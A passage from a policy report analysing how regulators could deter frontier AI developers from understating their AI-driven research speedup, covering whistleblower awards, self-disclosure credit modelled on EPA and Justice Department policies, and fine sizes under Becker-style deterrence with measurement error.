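Frontier developers have advertised research jobs with salaries above $300,000, not counting shares. The largest possible award from a $1 million fine would therefore be less than a year's pay for many of the people with the best evidence, and they would get it only if the government won and collected the money.

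Whistleblowers could also lose a lot of income. Dey and colleagues found that whistleblowers' income fell by about 8.6% in the long term, or $6,500 a year, while their expected award was about $140,000. Over ten years the average loss would total $65,000, less than half the expected award. For an AI researcher earning $500,000, an 8.6% drop would be $43,000 a year, or $430,000 over ten years. If the researcher expected an award of 20% of the fine and had a 50% chance of getting it, the fine would have to be $4.3 million for the researcher to break even.

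The real loss could be larger or smaller. Dey and colleagues couldn't see actual pay, so they used the median income of whistleblowers' neighborhoods. Someone who lost a $500,000 job and kept the same house would show no loss by that measure. AI research has few major employers, and a researcher known for reporting one of them might struggle to find work at the others. But skilled AI researchers are in demand well beyond those companies. Among 89 whistleblowers whose careers Dey and colleagues could trace, 52% found a next job at least as good as the old one.

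Retaliation is common even when it doesn't ruin a career. In the suits Dey and colleagues studied, more than a third of employee whistleblowers said their company had fired them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation.

Owning shares in the company further raises the financial cost of whistleblowing. If a researcher owns $5 million of the shares and the resulting news cuts their price by 10%, the researcher loses $500,000 even without retaliation. The executives who see the most sensitive estimates usually hold far more shares than that.

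An AI law with low fines should therefore set whistleblower awards separately from fines. The regulator could pay a minimum award, such as two years of the whistleblower's salary, from a fund that all large developers pay into. For salaries of $300,000 to $500,000, the award would be $600,000 to $1 million. That could equal an entire $1 million fine, but a regulator that relies on insiders for evidence has to offer them more than a few months' pay.

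### Weak claims, leaks and lost candor

Awards can attract many useless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The agency can permanently bar people who submit three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year.

An AI regulator would probably get far fewer tips, because few people work at frontier developers, and many of the tips could be sincere but useless. In the earlier example, three honest estimates of one company's speedup ranged from 1.3 to 2.5. An employee who believed 2.5 could think the company was lying when it reported 1.8. The law should therefore pay for evidence about what the company knew, not for a difference of opinion about the true speedup. Such evidence could be an estimate the company left off its list, a model it didn't count or an instruction to change a survey.

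Leaks are a bigger concern in AI than in most industries, because a document about research speed might also describe a valuable training method. A disloyal employee could copy files for a competitor and claim to be a whistleblower if caught. The False Claims Act reduces this risk by keeping complaints under seal at first. An AI law could go further by protecting only disclosures made through a secure government channel, and by letting employees describe a document and say where it is without copying it. The regulator could then demand the document from the company, but would have to act before anyone deleted it. Volkswagen employees deleted documents in that company's case.

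Business groups also argue that awards lead employees to skip their company's own reporting system. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would limit the award to 10% for anyone who sued without reporting internally first, and cap all awards at $15 million. The institute belongs to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members are often the defendants, but its concern is reasonable because a manager who hears about a missing estimate can correct the report within a week, while a government investigation could take years.

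The evidence doesn't support the prediction, however. Dey and colleagues found that the share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally didn't fall when awards became more attractive. According to the whistleblowers, companies ignored the internal report in most cases, opened an internal investigation in only 6%, and tried to cover up the problem in 10%. A rule that forced employees to report internally first would also warn dishonest managers that someone had noticed the problem.

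The SEC has a better approach. It doesn't require whistleblowers to report internally, but it can increase the award for those who do. It can also reduce an award for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal year 2025. An AI law would need the same rule on delay, because an employee who waited for a false figure to appear in four quarterly reports might otherwise earn four times as much as one who reported it the first time.

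Awards could also make people inside a company less frank with each other. Managers might stop sharing speedup estimates, or share them only with a few executives whose shares are worth more than any award. Dey and colleagues can't measure this because they studied only problems that ended in a lawsuit. But hiding estimates from its own researchers would also make a company's research harder to plan. A law that requires a written best estimate and names the people who must see it would make it harder to keep the number among a few executives. It would also increase the number of people who could report a false estimate.

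## Reduced penalties for companies that correct their own reports

A company's lawyers may prefer to wait and see whether anyone notices an error in a filed speedup figure if admitting it means paying the full fine. Some regulators therefore reduce the penalty when a company reports its own violation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done this under its Audit Policy since 1996.

### The Audit Policy

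EPA fines usually have two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the law, for instance by installing a filter two years late. The rest is punishment. Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the current version of the policy, a company owes none of the punitive part if it meets nine conditions:

1. It found the violation through an audit or a regular system for checking its own compliance.
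2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It came forward before an inspection, a complaint or a whistleblower's report, and before a regulator was about to find out anyway.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
6. It agreed to take steps to prevent a repeat.
7. It had not committed a similar violation at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five.
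8. The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not break an earlier order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets 75% off the punitive part. Suppose a company gained $200,000 from a violation and would normally owe another $1 million as punishment. It would pay $200,000 if it met all nine conditions and $450,000 if it missed only the first because it found the problem by luck.

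EPA says it keeps the right to recover the gain because companies have more reason to comply on time if delay earns them nothing, and because law-abiding competitors would otherwise be at a disadvantage. The agency can waive this part of the penalty too if the gain was insignificant.

The 21 days begin when any officer, director, employee or agent has an "objectively reasonable basis" for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. If a technician has good evidence of a leak on May 1 and the managers hear about it on June 1, the company has already missed the deadline. EPA doesn't have to prove what any executive knew. A similar rule would be useful at an AI developer whose analysts and lawyers rarely talk to each other.

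In mid-2026, EPA still offered the policy on the same terms, with an online system for most disclosures. In the memo *Reinforcing a "Compliance First" Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (2025), Pritzlaff, the acting head of EPA enforcement, told staff to promote voluntary audits and self-reporting. The memo also withdrew 2021 guidance that had encouraged outside audits and extra monitoring in settlements, and it required headquarters approval for outside audits. These last two changes could discourage self-reporting, because companies have less reason to report themselves if they expect fewer checks.

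### Compliance after disclosure

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor, and EPA refused credit because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. Either companies mostly disclose minor violations or EPA interprets the exclusion for serious harm or danger narrowly, so we can't tell from the total how often companies disclose serious violations.

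*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined whether disclosing violations is a sign that a company polices itself well, using data on American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act (Boston College, *Is Voluntary Disclosure a Signal of Effective Self-Policing?*). Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and had better environmental records. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies, which the results suggest was reasonable.

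An earlier version of the study was less encouraging. Abnormal events that released toxic pollution declined on average at facilities that had committed to police themselves, but Toffel and Short found strong evidence of a decline only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with a history of problems.

The companies also chose whether to disclose, unlike the randomly assigned plants in Gujarat. A company that had just hired a better environmental manager might disclose old violations and pollute less, even if disclosure had no effect on its pollution.

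Short's related research suggests that regulators should keep watching companies that promise to police themselves. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports that such companies comply better under certain conditions, and that watching them works better than warning them. An AI regulator should therefore keep auditing a developer that has corrected a figure, especially one with a poor record.

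### The Justice Department's policy

Correcting a false statement to a federal agency is not a defense to the crime, so a developer that comes forward depends on prosecutors being willing to drop the case. In March 2026, the Department of Justice published its first self-reporting policy that covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust.

The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* summarizes the terms. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains from the misconduct and compensate victims. A company that narrowly fails to meet these terms can usually get an agreement not to prosecute, with a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the sentencing range. If the low end were $1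 million, the fine would be between $250,000 and $500,000.

The policy has no 21-day limit. Prosecutors have usually treated disclosures within about six months as timely, according to an official quoted in *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026). In one 2023 case, prosecutors decided that about nine months was too long. If a developer reports quarterly, a six-month delay would leave a false figure in place for two reporting periods.

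The policy applies only to companies, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. The 2025 policy it replaced, for the department's Criminal Division, also defined full cooperation to include handing over all relevant evidence about the individuals involved. An executive who knowingly signed a false speedup figure could therefore protect the company by disclosing it and go to prison as a result. A developer should leave the decision whether to disclose to directors who had no part in the report.

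### When disclosure costs less than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled when a rational violator will report its own violation. A violator that stays silent has some probability of being inspected, and an inspection always reveals the violation and leads to the full fine. A violator that reports pays a smaller amount for certain. If it cares only about the average cost, it will report when the smaller amount is no greater than the full fine multiplied by the probability of inspection.

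If the fine for an inaccurate report is $1 million and the chance of detection is 6%, a company that stays silent pays $60,000 on average. Disclosing the error with a 75% reduction would cost it $250,000, so it has no financial reason to disclose. The reduction would have to be at least 94% for disclosure to cost no more than silence.

Raising the fine doesn't solve this. With a $100 million fine, silence would cost $6 million on average and disclosure with a 75% reduction would cost $25 million. A 75% reduction would be enough only if the chance of detection were at least 25%.

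Kaplow and Shavell also showed that reducing the penalty need not encourage violations. If a company that reports itself pays exactly $60,000, a company deciding whether to break the rule faces the same average penalty as before. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. This saving would be small with only a handful of frontier developers, but the regulator would also get the correct figure, which was the purpose of the report.

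Waiving the punitive fine entirely would make disclosure cheaper for a company than staying silent, unless it also has to repay a large gain. The table uses a $1 million punitive fine and a 6% chance of detection throughout.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 75% reduction, no gain to repay | $250,000 | $60,000 |
| Full waiver, no gain to repay | $0 | $60,000 |
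| Full waiver, $200,000 gain to repay | $200,000 | $72,000 |
| 75% reduction, and a $10,000 daily fine if someone else finds the error after a year | $250,000 | $279,000 |

In the third row, a company that is caught owes both the fine and the gain, so the expected cost of staying silent is 6% of $1.2 million, or $72,000. In the last row, a year of daily fines adds $3.65 million to what a silent company would owe if caught. That brings the total to $4.65 million and the expected cost to 6% of that, or $279,000.

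Companies also consider factors that the model leaves out. Andrews and colleagues list the expense and disruption of a government investigation of unknown length, and the publicity when it ends. They add that a company can still earn meaningful credit by cooperating after it is caught. If that credit halved the fine, staying silent in the first row would cost only $30,000. A regulator that wants companies to come forward should therefore give much less credit to those that cooperate only after they are caught.

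### A duty to correct and credit for correcting

Under a duty to correct, a company commits a separate violation if it learns that a figure is wrong and leaves it in place. Credit for correcting a report reduces the fine for the original error. If a law imposes only the duty, a company might hide an error to avoid the original fine. Credit alone may be too weak to make disclosure worthwhile, as in the table's first row. An AI law should have both, and the last row shows how they can work together.

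A duty to correct reports can conflict with reduced penalties for correcting them if the law defines "voluntary" to exclude required disclosures. Under the Justice Department's policy, a company that already had to disclose its misconduct doesn't qualify for the best terms, according to McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy*. If an AI law copied this rule, the duty to correct would reduce the credit for every correction. The EPA's Audit Policy handles this better because it requires a company to have found the violation voluntarily but still allows credit if the law then required the company to report it.

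EPA's rule gives no credit for violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring, such as a continuous emissions monitor. An AI law should give credit for errors that developers find through required internal searches. For example, it might require developers to search their planning documents every quarter for other speedup estimates. What they find depends on how hard they look, and a developer that gets no credit for what it finds has a reason not to look hard. Errors that an outside auditor finds first should not earn credit.

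The regulator could treat corrections as follows:

| What happened | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| New evidence changes an honest, careful estimate | No violation; the company files the new figure and explains the change |
| The company reports a careless error within 21 days of discovery | No punitive fine |
| The company reports a careless error late, before any investigation | 75% off the punitive fine; no daily fines |
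| The company admits an error after an investigation starts | No credit for correcting; a small reduction for cooperation |
| The company admits a deliberate understatement before any investigation | At most 75% off the punitive fine |

In each case that involves a violation, the company would also repay any gain.

California's good-faith exception should already protect a developer whose careful estimate turns out to be too low, and a fine would only discourage it from running better studies. When it revises the estimate, the developer should show the old and new figures side by side and say when it got the new evidence. If it had that evidence before the original filing, the revision wasn't honest. An honest revision shouldn't count as a previous violation if the developer later makes a careless mistake.

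The 21 days should start when any employee finds a concrete error, such as a missing internal model, but not when a researcher only suspects that the true figure is higher. For a new estimate, the period could start when someone sends it to a senior manager or uses it in a decision. The company would have 21 days to warn everyone who relies on the old figure, and up to 60 days from discovery to work out a new one.

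The regulator should waive daily fines for a company that comes forward before an investigation, however late. Otherwise, if an analyst finds a missing model on May 1 and the company reports it on August 1, 71 days late, the company would owe $710,000 for the delay alone at $10,000 a day. With the waiver, the company still loses part of its credit for reporting late, so it has a reason to be prompt.

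A company that corrects its figure after receiving a demand for documents usually shouldn't get a reduced penalty, because the regulator would probably have found the error anyway. EPA can make an exception if the company didn't know about a civil investigation and acted in good faith, and an AI regulator should be able to do the same.

Under the Audit Policy, a company gets no credit if an employee has already reported the violation to the government, so managers who suspect that an analyst has done so have little reason to disclose it quickly. The 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* let a company still qualify if the employee had also reported the problem internally and the company disclosed it within 120 days of that internal report. A similar exception with a 21-day limit would suit quarterly AI reports,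 and the analyst should still get a whistleblower award.

State attorneys general might not need new legislation to reduce penalties for companies that correct their own reports. EPA's Audit Policy is only guidance on how the agency settles cases, and an attorney general could publish similar guidance on settling cases under the state AI laws. A duty to correct reports, enforced by daily fines, would need a law or regulation.

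### Understating first and correcting later

Critics could object that a developer could exploit reduced penalties by deliberately reporting a low figure, using the time it gains, and then correcting the figure. Suppose a developer believes its speedup is 3 but reports 1.5, which lets it release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. It then claims to have just discovered the error. If the regulator waives the fine and ignores the gain, the company keeps the full $50 million.

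This objection is right about full waivers for deliberate lies. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company that plans ahead compares its gain from lying with the expected penalty for confessing or for staying silent, whichever is lower. If confessing carries no penalty, every profitable lie is worthwhile. The table therefore limits full waivers to careless errors and requires the company to repay its gain.

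The regulator might struggle to prove that the company gained $50 million. If it has the power to delay a release, as it would under the federal bills, it could offset the time the company gained by delaying its next model for a month. The delay would cost the company roughly what it gained, and nobody would have to calculate the amount.

However, a company that made $50 million from a lie will rarely volunteer to give it back. If the chance of detection is 6%, the company can expect to lose only $3 million of that gain on average by keeping quiet. Reduced penalties will therefore mainly encourage companies to correct honest and careless errors, and regulators will still need auditors and whistleblowers to find deliberate lies.

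A developer could also disguise deliberate understatements as careless ones. The Audit Policy's bar on repeat violations helps, because a violation that earned a reduction counts against the company for the next three years, which is twelve reports for a developer that files quarterly. The regulator can also track the direction of revisions. If honest errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, six upward corrections in a row would happen by chance only one time in 64. But honest estimates may be too low for a while if AI is improving faster than staff realize, so a series of upward corrections should lead to an audit before anyone makes an accusation.

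## Would penalties deter a developer from understating its research speedup?

Credit for corrections mostly helps with honest and careless errors. A developer considering a lie will care about what it could gain, how likely anyone is to find out, and what it would lose if they did.

### How earlier falsehoods came out

| Case | Who signed or spoke | State of mind to be proved | Who could check | How it emerged | What it cost |
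|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | The company, in a merger form and a written reply | Negligence | The European Commission, through internal documents | Facebook raised the subject itself before launching the feature | €110 million |
| HealthSouth | Chief executive and finance chief | Knowledge, in the criminal trial | Outside auditors, who missed it | Finance executives confessed | Chief executive acquitted, then ordered to pay almost $2.9 billion |
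| Volkswagen | An authorized representative | Intent, for the criminal charges | Anyone with a car and portable equipment | A university road test | More than €30 billion; four employees sentenced to prison without suspension |
| Boeing | Two pilots, in conversations and emails | Intent to defraud | The aviation regulator, in a simulator | A fatal crash | $2.51 billion, then $1.1 billion more; charge dismissed |
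| Eli Lilly | An executive who relied on a subordinate | Knowledge, including recklessness | The government, by auditing the pricing method | A private lawsuit on the government's behalf | $194 million |

No regulator in these cases discovered the falsehood just by checking the report it had received. The Commission could fine Facebook within a year because it only had to show negligence. Prosecutors had to prove what each defendant knew when they tried HealthSouth's chief executive and Boeing's chief technical pilot, and they lost both cases.

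Most of the money Volkswagen and Boeing paid went toward dealing with harm they had caused, but a court might never be able to trace any harm to an understated speedup.

### Becker's condition

Economists usually analyze deterrence with a model by Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to be better off than if they had spent their time and money on something else. If an offense brings in Y, the offender has a probability p of conviction, and the punishment is worth f in money, then the offender's expected utility is

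p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much the offender values a given amount of money. For someone who cares only about averages, this simplifies to Y − pf. The offense is therefore worthwhile if Y is greater than pf, the expected penalty. If a lie gains a company $100 million and it has a 10% chance of paying a fine, the fine must exceed $1 billion to deter it.

A regulator can raise the expected penalty by catching more offenders or by punishing them more severely. Becker showed that for people who like risk, raising the chance of punishment has a bigger effect than raising its severity by the same percentage. The opposite is true for people who dislike risk. Large companies with many shareholders may be close to risk-neutral, but their executives probably aren't, because they would serve any prison sentence themselves.

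Catching offenders costs money, but collecting a large fine costs little more than collecting a small one. In Becker's model, the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is therefore a tiny chance of an enormous fine. This works badly for reports of research speedup, because a regulator that can't measure the speedup accurately will sometimes fine an honest company.

### An example with measurement error

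Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's true speedup is 2.0, and the developer knows this but reports 1.4. The regulator audits a random 10% of reports and makes its own estimate of the speedup in each audit. The estimate is right on average but misses by a typical amount called the standard error.

The regulator fines the developer only if its estimate exceeds the report by at least 1.645 standard errors. With normally distributed errors, this rule wrongly punishes 5% of the honest reports it audits. If the standard error is 0.3, the calculation goes as follows:

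1. The regulator acts if its estimate is above 1.4 + (1.645 × 0.3), or about 1.89.
2. This cutoff is 0.355 standard errors below the true speedup of 2.0. An estimate will land above it about 63.9% of the time.
3. Only one report in ten gets an audit, so the chance of a sanction is 10% × 63.9%, or about 6.4%.
4. If understating gains the developer $100 million, the fine must be at least $100 million ÷ 0.0639, or about $1.6 billion.

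With a standard error of 0.6, the cutoff rises to about 2.39, so a regulator whose estimate was exactly right, at 2.0, would now do nothing. The estimate exceeds the cutoff about 25.9% of the time, the chance of a sanction falls to 2.6%, and the fine must be about $3.9 billion to deter understatement.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that both standard errors are realistic. METR estimated from benchmarks that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they used to. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this estimate, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.33. METR also said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Treating 1.3 to 3 as an 80% range gives a standard error of about 0.66. Isolating AI's contribution to the faster improvement would add more uncertainty.

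More frequent audits reduce the necessary fine a great deal:

| Share of reports audited | Chance of sanction (error 0.3) | Fine needed (error 0.3) | Chance of sanction (error 0.6) | Fine needed (error 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4% | $1.6 billion | 2.6% | $3.9 billion |
| 25% | 16% | $626 million | 6.5% | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | 32% | $313 million | 13% | $771 million |
| 100% | 64% | $157 million | 26% | $385 million |

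These fines are slightly too low because they were calculated as if honest developers are never fined. At a 10% audit rate, an honest report has a 0.5% chance of drawing a fine (5% of 10%). Lying raises that chance only to 6.4%, or to 2.6% with the larger error. To make honesty the better choice, the fine has to be about $1.7 billion, or $4.8 billion with the larger error.

False alarms would also cost honest developers an average of about $8 million per report with a fine of $1.6 billion, or about $19 million with a fine of $3.9 billion. Because this rule punishes only understatement, a cautious developer might report a speedup of 2.5 when it believed the figure was 2.0. The regulator would then have an inaccurate figure from a company that wasn't trying to hide anything.

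An audit is also more likely to catch a large understatement than a small one. With a standard error of 0.6, it would have a 13% chance of catching a developer that reported a speedup of 1.7 instead of 2.0, and about a 94% chance of catching one that reported 1.1 instead of 3.0. A developer that wanted to mislead the regulator would therefore probably understate its speedup only slightly.

Failing to detect small understatements may be tolerable. *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of accounting misstatements, found that letting small frauds go undetected can prevent large ones if the punishment is steep enough. A regulator could apply this by making the fine grow with the gap between the reported figure and the developer's own estimate. But even a small gap can matter if the true figure is just above a legal limit.

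The $100 million gain is also an assumption. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $4.2 billion a month. If understating let it release a model a month early, and the model raised revenue by 2.4%, it would gain $100 million in revenue. At 10%, the gain would be $417 million, and every fine in the table would have to be about four times as large. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period, which would make reporting a low figure even more valuable.

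### Evidence on detection

Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, so *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates their number using the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large US public companies used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers had good reason to look at them more closely.

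Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before this extra scrutiny, so it couldn't have deterred them. They assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies before the scandal, an assumption that earlier research supports. For example, if people had then exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, ordinary scrutiny would have caught at most a third of the frauds, since even the extra scrutiny may have missed some.

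Their best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It varied with the definition of fraud, from 29% (frauds that auditors exposed) to 52% (cases in which the SEC took formal action over a company's accounts). They also estimated that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before a court could decide whether they had intended to deceive anyone.

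If a regulator caught a third of understated speedups and fined the company each time it did, a $300 million fine would, on average, cancel out a $100 million gain. Catching a third looks optimistic, because almost nobody would see a confidential speedup report, whereas anyone can read a public company's accounts, and shareholders, analysts and short sellers look for mistakes in them.

Foreign bribery may be a closer comparison, since both sides of a bribe want to keep it secret. Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *Foreign Bribery*, studied all 143 American enforcement actions against public companies for bribing foreign officials between 1978 and May 2013. They estimated that a company paying bribes had a 6.4% chance of getting caught in a given year. (The match with the 6.4% in the example is a coincidence.) On average, companies could expect to profit from projects won with bribes, even after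 subtracting the bribe and the expected penalties.

### Evidence on lost reputation

A company caught lying can lose business as well as pay a fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that American authorities accused of misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and more than half of the companies paid no fine or settlement. But the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out.

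Karpoff and colleagues divided this loss into three parts. About a quarter came from investors correcting the price once they knew the company's true finances, and about 9% from expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds came from lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would now offer the company worse terms. Lost reputation cost more than 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties together.

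In their bribery study, the same researchers found almost no reputational loss unless the company had also committed financial fraud. Companies charged only with bribery lost an average of 2.6% of their share value, nearly all of it from legal costs. Those also charged with fraud lost 33.1%. Environmental violations also seem to cause little reputational loss. The asset manager Mirova summarizes a study in which shareholders lost an average of 0.62%, and the reputational part of the loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

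The likely reason is that a bad reputation mostly hurts companies that cheat the people they do business with. Investors who lost money because of false accounts will want better terms next time, but they have less reason to object to a bribe that won the company a contract or to pollution that harms other people.

### The case that existing penalties are enough

A large developer could lose far more than a fine. Suppose the discovery of a false speedup figure would cut the value of a $500 billion company by 1%, or $5 billion. Even with a 2.6% chance of discovery, the expected loss would be about $130 million, more than the $100 million gain. Customers who trust a developer with their data and code might well react strongly to news that it had lied to the government.

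Personal liability strengthens this argument, because executives bear all the risk of prison and get only a small part of the gain. Becker counted the cost of prison as the earnings a person loses plus the value they place on their freedom. If an executive owned 1% of the company, a $100 million gain would be worth $1 million to them. If prison and disgrace were as bad for them as losing $20 million, a 5% chance of conviction would be enough to deter them.

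In the example, the company has at most a 6.4% chance of being sanctioned, so almost four out of five sanctions would have to end with the executive's conviction for the penalties to deter understatement. In the earlier cases, a much smaller share did. The state AI laws also make a conviction less likely because they don't require anyone to sign or swear to the figure.

A bigger weakness of the argument about reputation is that many investors would welcome the news that a developer's research speedup was larger than it had told the regulator. The developer's shares could rise if the truth came out, whereas a company that inflates its profits is hiding bad news from its shareholders. The victims of the understatement would be the regulator and the public, as with pollution, and the evidence from pollution and bribery suggests that the reputational loss would be small. Lawmakers shouldn't count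 on that loss to deter a developer unless it has also misled its investors.

### The case for much larger fines

If concern for their reputation won't deter developers from understating their speedup, fines have to, and current fines look very small compared with the possible gains. The table shows the largest gain at which each penalty would still deter understatement, assuming a 10% audit rate and ignoring false alarms.

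| Penalty | Largest gain deterred (error 0.3) | Largest gain deterred (error 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million: a first violation under the American state laws | $64,000 | $26,000 |
| $220 million: Facebook's rate applied to $50 billion in revenue | $14 million | $5.7 million |
| $1.5 billion: the EU maximum for the same company | $96 million | $39 million |

Under a $1 million cap, a developer that stood to gain $100 million would still profit even if the regulator caught it every time, so better auditing alone could not deter it. The bribery study also supports larger penalties. Karpoff and colleagues calculated that total penalties would have to rise by 8.3 times before the average bribe stopped being worthwhile.

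But very large fines have practical limits. A company can't pay more than it has, and a court may hesitate to impose a $3.9 billion fine based on an estimate that could easily be wrong by 0.6. If judges demand more proof as a result, the chance of a sanction falls and the expected penalty may not rise. A fine that size would also be unfair to honest developers flagged by false alarms.

Karpoff and colleagues also calculated that deterring bribery without raising penalties would require increasing the chance of detection from 6.4% to 52.8% a year. An earlier version of their paper put the figure at about 58.5%, which Global Anticorruption Blog's *Should FCPA Sanctions Be Nine Times Larger?* (2014) called clearly unrealistic. It probably is unrealistic for bribery, since thousands of companies do business abroad. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could audit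 all of them.

### The case that fines can't police an unverifiable figure

Some people doubt that any fine can work, because nobody can prove what the true speedup was. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. A developer accused of understating its speedup could hire experts who would honestly defend its figure.

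The problem may also be getting worse. In the title of a November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. If the standard error in the example grew to 1.0, the chance of a sanction would fall to about 1.5% and the necessary fine would rise to about $6.8 billion.

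This argument is convincing against fining a company because a regulator's estimate is higher than the company's, but much less convincing against fining a company for hiding its own estimate.

If auditors checked every report, searched the company's planning documents each time, and had a 70% chance of finding the higher estimate, a fine of about $143 million would cancel out the $100 million gain. That is less than the $220 million that Facebook's rate would produce for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Honest developers would face little risk, since they would have no hidden estimate to find.

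The 70% is a guess, and if a company expected the search, it would try to lower that number. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider permanently placing outside auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, and cite the American regulators of nuclear power and national banks as models. Someone who worked in the building every day would be harder to fool than a team that visited once a quarter. Gujarat's experience suggests the company shouldn't choose or pay that person.

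Current American penalties would therefore do little to deter a developer that expected to gain millions of dollars from a false figure. EU-sized fines could deter it, but only with frequent audits and access to internal documents. Spending money on audits would also do more good than raising the maximum fine, because better evidence protects honest developers from mistaken fines, which a higher maximum would make larger.

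### Whether heavy penalties would stop companies from measuring

Large penalties could leave auditors with less to find. If an internal estimate can cost a company $1 billion, its lawyers may advise it not to make one. They could also commission the estimate themselves and then claim that it was confidential legal advice.

Developers still need estimates for planning, and a bad one could cost far more than a fine. OpenAI also measures its research for the public. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it argued that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. It planned to keep doing so even without a legal requirement, but it might reconsider if each published number increased its legal risk.

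A developer that refuses to measure its research speedup should face the same maximum fine as one that lies about it. If a missing estimate cost $1 million and a false one cost $1.6 billion, a developer that wanted to hide its speedup would not measure it. A daily fine for refusing to measure would also work well, because it would be clear whether the developer had complied.

Measuring badly is harder to prevent. A company could run a survey every quarter but ask vague questions and ignore the answers. So the regulator should set the questions, which wouldn't be a great burden. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate staff surveys as highly feasible because most organizations already have what they need to run them.

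### Statements to investors and the public

A developer that tells its regulator that AI barely helps its research may want to tell investors the opposite. OpenAI's September report contains several figures that a regulator could compare with a confidential filing. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labor. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

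If a company published numbers like these and then reported a speedup of 1.05, the regulator would have good reason to ask questions, but the figures wouldn't prove that 1.05 was false. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as such metrics, and that its researchers had much more computing power than in 2025. In the past six months, people had also needed to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

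A developer's figures for staff productivity and overall progress can differ widely without contradicting each other. Anthropic's staff reported in March that AI had made them about four times as productive, but the company said its overall progress had sped up by well under a factor of two. It estimated that doubling its rate of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a lower guess, that people would need to work only about five times as fast.

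These assumptions give very different results. Suppose overall progress equals productivity raised to some fixed power, as in Greenblatt's rule. If doubling the rate of progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. If doubling takes only a fivefold gain, the factor is about 1.8. A developer could report a fourfold productivity gain to investors and a 1.3-fold speedup in progress to its regulator, and defend both figures.

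The regulator should therefore ask for the calculation that connects the two numbers. When a developer files a speedup figure, it could attach every public statement it made that quarter about AI's effect on its research and explain how each is consistent with that figure. If the developer has to assume a 40-fold requirement to make its figures agree, an auditor can check whether its own planners use the same assumption.

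This comparison works only while companies want to boast to investors. A developer that expected its regulator to read its investor presentations could replace the numbers in them with vague praise for its researchers, though that might not satisfy investors. If it lied to investors as well as the regulator, it would risk the kind of reputational loss that followed accounting fraud.
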